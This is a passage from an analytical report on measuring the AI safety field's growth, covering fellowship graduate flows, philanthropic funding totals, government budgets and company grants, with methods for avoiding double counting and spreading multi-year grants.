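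Clay's data and the 2024 MATS survey give rough estimates. In Clay's data, 87.6% of fellows had not done an AI safety fellowship before. In the MATS survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% in independent research. McAleese's 2025 list leaves out independent research.

| Step | Share kept | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a fellowship in 2026 (midpoint) | | 2,250 |
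| Had not done one before | 87.6% | 1,970 |
| Work on AI safety afterwards | 80% | 1,580 |
| Have a job or internship | 63% | 990 |

These two corrections remove over a third of the apparent inflow. If a tenth of McAleese's 1,104 people also leave during the year (an assumed figure), the field grows by about 880 people, or 80%, which is still twice the 40% recorded in the past. With no other change, growth would fall to 40% if the retention rate were about 45%.

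A larger estimate of the field also closes much of the gap. The middle estimate, which adds more company staff and conference authors, is about 2,400 people. With the same inflow of 990 and a tenth leaving, a field of that size grows by 31%. Including the independent researchers raises the inflow to 1,580 and growth to 56%. Direct hires would raise both growth rates. This many fellows would therefore imply an extraordinary growth rate for a field of 1,100, but not for one of two or three thousand.

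Several explanations could be true at once. Each predicts something that an analyst could check.

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The headcount is too low | Take 100 graduates who have AI safety jobs and see how many of their employers appear on McAleese's list |
| The number of fellows is too high, or includes many part-time participants | Collect completion lists from every programme, with weeks and hours per week |
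| The same people finish several fellowships | Match the lists by scrambled email address, so that nobody has to share names |
| Retention is below 80% at most programmes | Look up everyone who finished in 2024, including those who never answered a survey |
| Graduates work where headcounts do not look | Record whether each one is employed, in an extension, studying or independent |
| Graduates fill posts that others would have taken | Ask employers whom they would have hired instead, and count new posts separately from new hires |
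| The field really did more than double | Repeat the 2025 count with the same organisations and rules, then add new ones separately |

Lower retention is among the more likely explanations. Żurek thought it unlikely that the rate across all late-stage fellowships was much above 80%, and saw several reasons for it to be lower, especially after short or remote programmes. MATS is prestigious and selective, but its newest figure has fallen to 75%, and Talos reports 70%. If the many participants in part-time projects stay in the field at half the rate of MATS fellows, the average across all participants could easily be near 50%.

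Timing probably explains some of the gap. The extension at MATS typically starts about two weeks after the main programme and can last a year, so someone who finished the main programme in August 2026 may not look for a job until September 2027. Pivotal offers up to six months of extra funding and accepted about 90% of applications for it in its last cohort. A headcount at the end of 2026 would miss many of that year's graduates unless it included trainees. Ten weeks of full-time work is about 0.19 of a year, so 2,250 fellows would supply about 430 researcher-years during the programmes alone. Including or excluding that work could change the narrow total by more than a third.

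Displacement is the hardest explanation to check because it depends on what employers would have done otherwise. Żurek reports that organisations have trouble finding senior researchers and so choose juniors who can work with little supervision, which suggests there are more junior candidates than posts. If so, an extra hundred graduates would mostly raise the number of applicants per job, whereas they would enlarge the field if posts were empty for lack of juniors. Vacancy records would distinguish the two cases, because an employer that fills junior posts within weeks from a long list of suitable candidates is not short of graduates.

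The flow also affects which growth curve the field follows. If F people join every year and a fixed share x of the workforce leaves, the workforce approaches a ceiling of F/x. A field of 2,400 people with 990 joining each year and a tenth leaving would grow by 31% in the first year. After five years it would have about 5,500 people and be growing by 8% a year, approaching a ceiling of 9,900. For the growth rate to stay constant, the number joining must grow at the same rate. MATS's summer cohorts have grown by 26% a year, but its move to three cohorts is a one-time increase. An analyst watching for a slowdown should therefore track the number of distinct people who finish a fellowship each year, since that number could stop growing while the total workforce was still rising.

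## Adding up philanthropic money

Foundations and wealthy individuals pay for many of the institutes, university groups and fellowships in the earlier counts. Totals of their grants can be misleading, because the same dollar can appear in two funders' records and a three-year grant can be counted entirely in one year. Adding up grants should otherwise be easier than counting people, since each grant has an amount, a recipient and usually a date.

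An analyst can estimate yearly philanthropic funding from grant databases and from funders' own statements. The databases list individual awards that anyone can check, but they are incomplete and updated late. The statements can include grants that are not yet public, but each funder decides for itself what to count and usually gives only a total. The safest approach is to record both figures and explain the gap between them, starting with the largest funder, where an error matters most.

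### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. The main data series on its funding comes from its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September by the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose 109%, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, at least 185% more than in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

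Other figures for the same funder look quite different.

| Figure for Coefficient Giving ($ million) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own statement: technical safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 (on track) |
| Own statement: technical safety alone | 46 | 157 | |
| Public database: Navigating Transformative AI Fund | | 324.3 | 240.6 so far |
| Public database: the same fund plus the GCR Opportunities Fund | | 409.3 | 286.9 so far |
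| McAleese's outside estimate | 63.6 | | |

The technical figures come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The database totals come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the grant platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November.

The public database differs from the statements partly because the two categorize spending differently. The GCR (global catastrophic risk) Opportunities Fund also pays for work on other catastrophic risks, so the $409 million probably includes some money that has little to do with AI. But the $351 million is more than the database shows for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Either the database is missing some grants or some of the field-building money is in the GCR Opportunities Fund.

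Missing grants account for most of the gap for 2026. The two funds list $286.9 million for the year so far, which is less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August. Manifund identified three missing awards: $160 million for the new alignment research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

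Totals for past years also change. The GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified grants. Analysts should therefore save a dated copy of the database with each estimate so that others can reproduce it.

Delays in publishing grants can make rising funding appear to fall. In *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update*, Jacco (2025) added up grants from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and concluded that their giving had declined since 2022. For some funders, he had doubled the grants listed for the first half of 2025 to estimate the full year. Readers then pointed him to missing sources and to a discussion suggesting that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of the organization's 2025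 spending on catastrophic risks. After adding more data, he withdrew the conclusion.

Delays also help explain why older outside estimates for 2024 are so low. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which McAleese updated in January 2025, put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2024 at $63.6 million, 38% of the $168 million the funder now reports. McAleese worked from the public database within weeks of the year's end, before late entries could appear. He also defined AI safety more narrowly, as research aimed at reducing risks from highly advanced AI. His figure is above the $46 million for technical safety alone, so the gap probably lies mainly in field-building, security and grants published later.

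Joining his estimate to the current database would therefore be a serious mistake. The combined series would show funding rising fivefold in one year, from $63.6 million to $324.3 million, when the funder's own series shows it doubling.

### The other funders

The bulletin lists 13 funders, with totals for their 2025 giving and expected 2026 giving. The evidence behind the 2026 figures varies widely.

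| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Funder's plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target, since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Funder's plan ("up to") |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Funder's plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
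| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Organiser's forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Extrapolation from grants to date |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about 10 | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Extrapolation from grants to date |
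| Transformative AI Fund, formerly Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Estimate from money left when the old fund closed |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The rows sum to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, a rise of 227%. The funders' own plans, targets and forecasts make up 78% of the 2026 total, and estimates, extrapolations and private information make up 19%. Only the remaining 3%, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, comes from a finished round with a public list of grants.

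Confirmed grants for 2026 add up to roughly $600 million, about a third of the expected total. The public lists contain about $360 million of this: $286.9 million from Coefficient Giving, $63.1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $7.1 million through Manifund and $0.7 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The three awards missing from Coefficient Giving's database add $240 million. The final figure for the year will be higher, because Coefficient Giving has committed more than its database shows, but the remaining two-thirds is still a forecast.

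The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, has the longest series of annual figures. On its website, SFF lists $33 million for 2023, $41 million for 2024, $35 million for 2025 and $64 million for 2026. Most of the 2026 figure comes from a round with $63.13 million in recommended funding across 115 grants. SFF had expected to distribute $14–28 million in that round. It has already revised the result down by about $1.4 million and warns that details may change again.

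The jump in 2026 came from a second donor, Moskovitz, who funds $29 million of the round. Tallinn funds the other $34.1 million, about what the whole fund gave in 2025.

SFF also makes grants outside AI safety, and its total again depends on which record is used. For 2024, McAleese found $19.86 million in SFF grants and classed $13.2 million of it as AI safety, while the fund's website lists $41 million. Excluding grants outside AI safety explains only about $7 million of the $28 million gap. The website counts all the "gifts and grants" that SFF has organised, so it may include money given outside the main rounds.

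Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, and most of the money it reports was given by others on its recommendation. A staff member put its AI safety total for 2025 at over $60 million, more than double the 2024 total. A later job advertisement listed over $75 million, but that figure covers all of Longview's causes. Longview aimed for $200 million in 2026, according to hiring material it has since removed.

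Manifund's earlier forecast for Longview, in the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, was even higher, at about $350 million. The running total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million to $266 million in half a year, and Manifund doubled the increase. This method assumes that every dollar added to the total was new and that the second half of the year would match the first. The reduction from $350 million to $200 million is larger than the combined 2026 figures of the seven smallest funders in the table.

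The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest row to judge. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defences and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. Across all its programmes, including medical research, it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements but paid out only about $200 million by late September, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund. So the $250 million for AI safety can only be a figure for commitments, and the figure for payments would be much lower.

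Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, compared with $30 million in 2025. The $100 million is a maximum and covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, had "mobilized" over $60 million by August, which can mean raised as well as granted, and planned to reach about $100 million by December. The bulletin has no Astralis figure for 2025, but the foundation reports deploying more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or about $20 million a year at an even pace. Treating the missing figure as zero makes the field's growth look faster than it was.

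The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, shrank while total giving grew. It gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. For 2026, its public database shows $0.69 million and its payout chart shows $1.52 million. It closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left, $0.9 million of which went to start its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work, and several of them now make grants elsewhere. The fall therefore reflects reorganisation at the fund at least as much as any loss of donor interest.

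Announced funding may also never be granted. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund, the money seems not to have materialised, and it left the fund out of its table. It also left out the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.1 million in grants in 2025, so the table has errors in both directions.

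Manifund's Trace, a searchable database of grants, is a starting point for rebuilding the series. At its launch in August 2026, *Announcing Trace* gave its size as $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants, with rough estimates for funders that publish nothing. By November it covered $3.5 billion across 4,900 grants. Manifund (2026) warns on the site that AI software assigned most of the cause labels and that they may be wrong.

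Trace includes lump estimates large enough to affect growth rates. It attributes $47 million in all to AISTOF, a fund that makes quick grants for time-sensitive work, but itemises grants for only 9% of that. It puts AISTOF's 2026 giving at $25 million, while the bulletin, which Manifund also compiles, puts it at $40 million. Any growth rate calculated from Trace should first exclude the lump estimates, then add them back as a separate line.

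### Money counted twice

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to fund A, which makes $6 million in research grants and passes $4 million to fund B, which also spends it on research grants. The two funds report $10 million and $4 million, or $14 million together, but researchers receive $10 million. The correct total is

net total = sum of all funders' giving − money passed from one listed funder to another

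The analyst can subtract the transfer from A's figure or from B's, but has to apply the same rule every year.

At least three transfers may be counted twice in the bulletin's 2026 table. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. BlueDot's $11 million for 2026 probably includes some of that money. AISTOF paid out $2.8 million through Manifund's platform by November, and both organisations may count it. The LTFF contributed about $2 million to Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which several donors share a panel of evaluators, and that sum appears in two rows. The double counting comes to at most $16 million, under 1% of the total.

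Moskovitz's personal gifts are a bigger uncertainty. He put $29 million into SFF's round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient Giving includes these sums in its billion, the table counts another $34 million twice, which raises the overlap to $50 million, or 3%. Manifund judged that overlaps should not change the overall picture much, and that seems right for the transfers that outsiders can trace.

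Advice to donors is harder to trace than transfers of money. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving offers to connect donors with Longview and AISTOF. If a donor takes advice from two organisations before making one gift, both can truthfully report having directed the money. In the extreme case, every dollar Longview directs also appears in another row, and removing the duplicates would lower the 2026 total by 11%. To establish the actual overlap, Longview would have to share a list of its grants, even if only confidentially.

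Investments can also be counted twice. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that when it invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Its purchase of shares in an AI safety company could then be counted as safety funding, and its donation of those shares as global health funding. A data series on AI safety funding should include the cash invested and ignore the later donation.

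Another approach is to add up what each charity received, leaving out charities that regrant, which counts each dollar once however many funders handled it. A reader suggested this to Jacco, who had already looked into it and found the data much harder to get than he had imagined. It would still be feasible for the 20 or 30 largest recipients, whose published accounts could be used to check the funders' totals.

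### Grants that last several years

Coefficient Giving reports commitments, so an analyst who wants to know how much money supported the field in a given year has to spread its multi-year grants over their terms.

| Grant from Coefficient Giving | Amount ($ million) | Term | Per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | over 70 | 2 years | 35 |
| Epoch AI | 68 | 3 years | 23 |
| Kairos | 50 | 2 years | 25 |
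| Resolution | 108, plus 52 if it meets conditions | not stated | 36, if the 108 lasts 3 years |
| Total | 296, plus 52 conditional | | 119, without the conditional part |

Kairos, which trains and supports people entering the field, announced its grant on the Effective Altruism Forum. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. Resolution describes $108 million of this grant as the base and says the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. The conditional part belongs in a separate column until Resolution meets the conditions. The base also includes a small budget for regranting, which could produce another double count in later years.

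The four grants add $348 million to Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure if they are counted in full. Without Resolution's conditional $52 million, they total $296 million, or $119 million a year over their terms, assuming three years for Resolution. Counting only that annual amount would cut the 2026 figure from $1 billion to about $770 million.

Even $119 million overstates spending in 2026, because much of this money arrived in the second half of the year. If Redwood's two years of funding began on 1 September 2026, only four of the 24 months and about $12 million of the $70 million fall in that year.

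Fairness requires spreading older grants too. BlueDot's $25.6 million from 2025 is still paying for work in 2026, at $8.5 million a year. If every grant lasted exactly T years and started at the beginning of the year in which the funder awarded it, the money available in year t would be

S(t) = [C(t) + C(t−1) + … + C(t−T+1)] / T

where C is the amount committed in each year. For Coefficient Giving with T = 2, the result is (168 + 351)/2 = $260 million for 2025 and (351 + 1,000)/2 = $676 million for 2026. Growth between the two years falls from 185% to 160%.

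Spreading the grants has a larger effect on the year after a jump. If Coefficient Giving committed another $1 billion in 2027, its commitments would not grow, but the money available for work would rise by 48%, from $676 million to $1 billion. An analyst who followed commitments would report that growth had stopped while grantees' budgets were still rising fast. When commitments grow at a constant rate, spreading lowers each year's total but doesn't change the growth rate.

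Spreading multi-year grants over the years they cover can also make growth look faster. Coefficient Giving describes its $68 million grant to Epoch AI as more than double its support over the previous four years. The earlier support was therefore under $34 million, or less than $8.5 million a year. The new grant provides $23 million a year, at least 2.7 times as much.

The bulletin counts multi-year money inconsistently. For the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund entered about $10 million for 2026 from the German investor Jan Beckers's pledge of €50 million over three to seven years. For Coefficient Giving, it entered whole commitments. Spreading Coefficient Giving's commitments over their terms in the same way would lower the 2026 total, probably by a few hundred million dollars, because most of its individual catastrophic-risk grants larger than $20 million were made this year.

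### Dependence on one funder

In the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in 2025 (409 of 566) and is expected to supply 54% in 2026 (1,000 of 1,852). A second measure of concentration uses every funder's share. It is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares, which equals the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration. This number rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 3.0 in 2026.

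The fall in concentration depends heavily on forecasts. Excluding Coefficient Giving, the table's total grows 442%, from $157 million to $852 million, but $416 million of the 2026 figure comes from funders with zero or no figure for 2025. Funding from the seven others, which have figures for both years, grows 177%, from $157 million to $436 million, compared with 144% for Coefficient Giving.

Going back to 2024 requires dropping most of the table. Four funders have usable figures for all three years.

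| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, own series | 168 | 351 | 1,000 |
| Longview | at most 30 | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | 5.4 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | 244 | 447 | 1,268 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 69% | 78% | 79% |
| Growth of the total | | 83% | 184% |
| Growth without Coefficient Giving | | 26% | 179% |

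Coefficient Giving accounted for nearly all the growth from 2024 to 2025, with an increase of $183 million, compared with $20 million for the other three funders combined. The 179% rise for those three in 2026 comes mostly from Longview's withdrawn target. Without Longview, the other two, SFF and the LTFF, gave $46 million in 2024, $36 million in 2025 and $68 million in 2026. The 2026 figure falls to $39 million without Moskovitz's $29 million, then rises to $49 million with Tallinn's $10 million pledge to Lightcone Commons, which is about the same as in 2024. The best-documented money from outside the Moskovitz fortune has therefore hardly grown, though newer donors such as those behind Astralis may change that.

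Money credited to one funder can also come from several donors. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, and over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. If its AI safety funding had the same mix, about a fifth of the $409 million came from other donors, and Good Ventures supplied about 58% of the year's total rather than 72%.

The largest funder's giving depends partly on what other funders give. When Coefficient Giving appealed for more donors in 2025, it explained that many grantees want less than half of their income to come from Good Ventures. A dollar from another donor can therefore allow a grantee to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. In such cases, the growth rate without Coefficient Giving understates the effect of other donors' money, while the growth rate with it credits one funder for increases that depended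 on two.

Extrapolating from past funding is risky when the total depends on one organisation, because its plans can change within months. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, since staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. By September it expected that giving to nearly triple, partly because it believed very powerful AI might arrive sooner and wanted to prepare the field for new donors. Neither reason implies that its giving will grow by a constant percentage each year, and it says that lack of staff time is now the main limit on its growth.

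### Whether the totals are exponential

Coefficient Giving's commitments grew 2.1-fold in 2025 and are on track to grow at least 2.8-fold in 2026. This rising growth rate fits neither a simple exponential nor an S-curve.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the three totals gives average growth of 144% a year, a doubling every nine or ten months. With only three points, the usual 95% range for that rate runs from −22% to about +660%. Giving rose each year, but three totals are almost no evidence of whether it grew at a constant rate. SFF's four totals have the same problem, with a fitted rate of 20% a year and a range from −22% to +85%.

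The fitted curve for Coefficient Giving quickly becomes implausible when extended. It reaches $2.3 billion in 2027 and about $14 billion in 2029, while *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put Moskovitz's entire net worth at about $12 billion. His fortune may have grown since, and other donors could join, but a curve that exceeds its main funder's estimated wealth within three years is not a credible forecast. Multiplying August's $352 million by 12 would give $4.2 billion a year, which is an even worse guide because it extrapolates from a single large month.

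The 2024 starting point is nearly as uncertain as the trend. McAleese's total for all sources that year was $111 million, including some government and company grants, while the four funders above gave about $244 million. Coefficient Giving estimated in 2025 that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion a year, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450–750 million. Measured against these figures, the bulletin's $566 million for 2025 would mean anything from a fall of 25% to a rise of more than 400% in one year. The high estimate presumably uses a broader definition, and neither it nor McAleese's can be used with the bulletin's total to calculate growth.

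The safest reading is that one funder greatly increased its commitments, starting in 2025 and by much more in 2026, and that other donors plan to follow. To test whether growth is exponential, an analyst would need final figures for 2026 and at least two more years, all using the same definition, with multi-year grants spread over the years they cover and Coefficient Giving shown separately. If Coefficient Giving's commitments came to $1.2 billion in 2027, for example, they would have grown 20% but would be only slightly more than half of what the fitted curve predicts.

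## Adding up government and company money

Philanthropic totals leave out spending by governments and AI companies. Governments publish budgets, but one budget often pays for regulation and routine testing as well as research. Companies publish almost nothing about the cost of their safety teams, so outsiders have to estimate it from headcounts.

### Public budgets

Each entry for public money should give the amount, the period, the purpose and whether the money was proposed, enacted or spent, because the sums at each stage often differ.

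| Programme | Amount | Period | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £66m | 2025/26 | Testing, research and grants | Budget |
| UK AISI | £60m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | The same | Plan |
| UK AISI, extra money | £120m | None given | Testing, research and technical standards | Announced October 2026 |
| Alignment Project | over £27m | First round | Research grants of up to £1m | Awarded; includes company and donor money |
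| ARIA, UK | £220m, rising to £400m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | All its research, including Safeguarded AI | Plan |
| CAISI, US | up to $10m | Fiscal year 2026 | Testing, research and standards | Enacted |
| CAISI, US | $28m | Fiscal year 2027 | The same | Requested |
| National Science Foundation (NSF), US | $7.0bn | Fiscal year 2027 | All its science funding | House bill |
| AI Forge, US | about $1.5m per award | One year | University research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance | Taking applications until 6 November 2026 |

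The British figures come from DSIT (2025), the science department to which AISI belongs. Its plan cut the institute's budget by 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, and then held it flat for four years "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in the fourth year would buy what £56.5 million buys in the first. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The entry for the institute gives no period for the spending. Spread evenly, the money would raise the annual budget to £100 million over the three years to 2029/30, or to £84 million over five years.

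Departments can also spend less than they budget. Britain's public spending watchdog found that DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, about 5% of its budget (NAO, 2025). DSIT warns that its plans may not match what it spends, so the analyst should replace each planned figure with the actual one once audited accounts appear.

ARIA funds high-risk research across many sciences. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave, is a small part of the agency's £220 million, so that total can't be used as the programme's funding. ARIA's programme budgets are also provisional. The chair's letter in its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* describes redirecting money when projects don't work out. Adding up the programme's signed contracts would give a more reliable figure.

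In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. The agreement behind the 2026 budget, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million to new work through CAISI. ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives both figures as fixed amounts. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's current funding at $11.0 million and the 2027 request at $28.0 million, a rise of 155%.

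The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $844 million to $729 million, and the House committee's version would give them slightly less. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget when Gates and Szakal presented these figures in June.

The 2026 budget shows why the analyst should check what a headline figure includes. The Senate Appropriations Committee announced that it had rejected a $150 million cut and would invest $1.25 billion in NIST's research, $392 million more than the year before. Gates and Szakal's breakdown shows that $405 million of that goes to projects that members of Congress chose. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by 1.6%.

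NSF, which pays for much American university science, faces larger cuts. According to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), the President asked for a cut of nearly 55%, while the House bill would cut 20%, or about $1.75 billion. Neither percentage shows what would happen to safety research, because NSF could protect or drop particular programmes. Measuring the effect on safety research would require searching NSF's public award records with the same terms every year and spreading each grant over its duration.

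AI Forge is a new programme that NSF runs with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA (2026), its research topics come from the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which asked for work on interpretability, robustness against attack and AI control (methods that keep an AI system within authorised limits). The programme's forum page, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Ten awards of $1.5 million each would add $15 million, but most of that would pay for work in 2027, so the programme adds little or nothing to research in 2026.

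For governments without a usable budget figure, an analyst can estimate spending from headcounts. AISI's £66 million, at $1.34 to the pound, is about $1.2 million for each of the 75 staff McAleese counted. CAISI's $11 million is $1.1 million for each of its 10. McAleese also listed 50 people at the European AI Office and 15 at two Chinese bodies. These 65 people would cost $72 million at CAISI's rate, or $13 million at an assumed $200,000 each for salary and office costs. The lower figure is more plausible for officials who write guidance and need little computing power.

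McAleese's list omits the institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so even the higher figure leaves them out. The Alignment Project names the Canadian and Australian institutes among its backers, but its total does not show how much each gave.

### Separating research from testing and administration

AISI's budget pays for research, model testing and grants to outsiders. DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Designing a new test for dangerous abilities is research, but running an existing test on another model is closer to inspection. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes AISI's £5 million fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000 per project.

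If B is the budget, E the external research grants, r the share of staff time that goes to research and a the share that goes to administration, then

research money = E + (B − E) × r / (1 − a)

Dividing by 1 − a, where a is the share of staff time spent on administration, spreads administrative costs proportionally over the other work. Suppose AISI spends £5 million of its £60 million budget on grants, and its staff spend 40% of their time on research, 45% on testing and policy, and 15% on administration. Research receives 5 + 55 × 0.40/0.85, or about £31 million, roughly half the budget. These shares are invented, but AISI could supply real ones from its staff plans, and an outsider could approximate them by sorting job titles.

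CAISI's budget also needs to be split by purpose. Its 2027 request covers testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also the analysis of Chinese models and the worldwide adoption of American AI. The European AI Office exists largely to enforce a law, so most of its budget goes to governance.

The name of a government body or program is a poor guide to its purpose. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has also dropped "safety" from the name of its industry consortium and changed the group's scope. AI Forge is labeled a national-security program, but it covers interpretability and control, which are technical safety research under almost any definition.

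American documents since 29 September 2026 are also harder to search, because an executive order, described in Space.com's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". One AI Forge page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, already calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A search for "AI safety" in the 2027 budget papers could therefore find nothing and wrongly suggest that funding had been cut.

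### Announcements that repeat old money

In June 2025 Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that AISI would receive £240 million. DSIT's October 2025 plans list the same money as £60 million a year for four years, so counting both would give £480 million. The £240 million meant a smaller annual budget for AISI, although the June announcement could be mistaken for an increase.

The Alignment Project, AISI's fund for outside researchers, has produced even more overlapping figures.

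| Announcement | Figure | New money |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, July 2025 | over £15m | £15m |
| OpenAI's grant | £5.6m, or $7.5m | £5.6m |
| First 60 awards, with new partners | £27m | £6.4m |
| Simple sum | £47.6m | £27m |

AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) gives the project's launch funding, and the institute later announced an additional £12 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* shows that this increase includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI reports its grant in dollars, so a careless researcher would count it as a separate gift. Simply adding the announced figures gives a total that is 76% too high.

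A ledger with one row per pot of money prevents double counting. If a new announcement raises the total in an existing row, only the increase counts as new money, and otherwise the announcement adds nothing. Each row should also split the money by source, because governments and companies are not the project's only backers. Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF also contribute, and their money already appears in the philanthropic totals. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and ARIA contribute from other public budgets.

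Safety can be a small part of a large funding package. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes a £600 million package. A fifth of it, £120 million, is extra money for AISI. The Treasury's security list also includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence, and the wider plan includes £60 million for investment in British AI companies.

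### Company grants and donated compute

Money that companies give to outside groups is easier to trace than what they spend internally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading AI companies, started its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with "$10 million+". Manifund reports that the fund distributed most of this in 2024 and 2025, or about $5 million a year. The fund announced no grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

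Mercor, which connects experts with AI companies that need training data, committed $5 million in September 2026. Its fund accepts applicants only in the US and UK and pays their institutions. Part of each award can be time from experts on Mercor's platform, so the cash will be less than $5 million. Mercor didn't say over what period it will spend the money. Even if it spends everything within a year, its fund would only replace what the Forum's fund used to give.

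NVIDIA made a much larger pledge in October 2026, to donate computing power "valued at $250 million", rather than cash, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The pledge runs for five years, and its annual value of $50 million is about 60% of AISI's planned annual budget.

- NVIDIA set the value. If researchers could rent the same machines elsewhere for half the price, the donation is worth $25 million a year to them.
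- Compute can't pay salaries. A group with no money to hire anyone gains little from it.
- Part of the compute goes to university laboratories that also develop new kinds of AI model, and some of that work may count as safety only on a broad definition.

An analyst should put donated compute in its own column, at the stated value and at a market price, and record how many compute hours researchers use. The same applies to the model credits worth up to £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so the credits mostly fall outside AI safety research.

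Some grants combine company, public and philanthropic money. A 2026 call for research on how AI agents behave in groups, for example, offered up to $10 million from Google DeepMind, Google.org, ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation together. Without a breakdown by type of funder, a tally has to list this money in a single row for pooled funds.

Outside evaluators working within a company are another borderline case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, or two person-years. Their pay counts as an external contract if it comes from OpenAI, but is already in the philanthropic totals if Apollo covers it from its grants. The compute that OpenAI lends them is a company contribution either way.

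### Spending inside the companies

OpenAI says in its grant announcement that it invests heavily in alignment and safety research, but gives no amount. The best-known promise about internal resources was its 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power, but Fortune reported that the intended team never received it.

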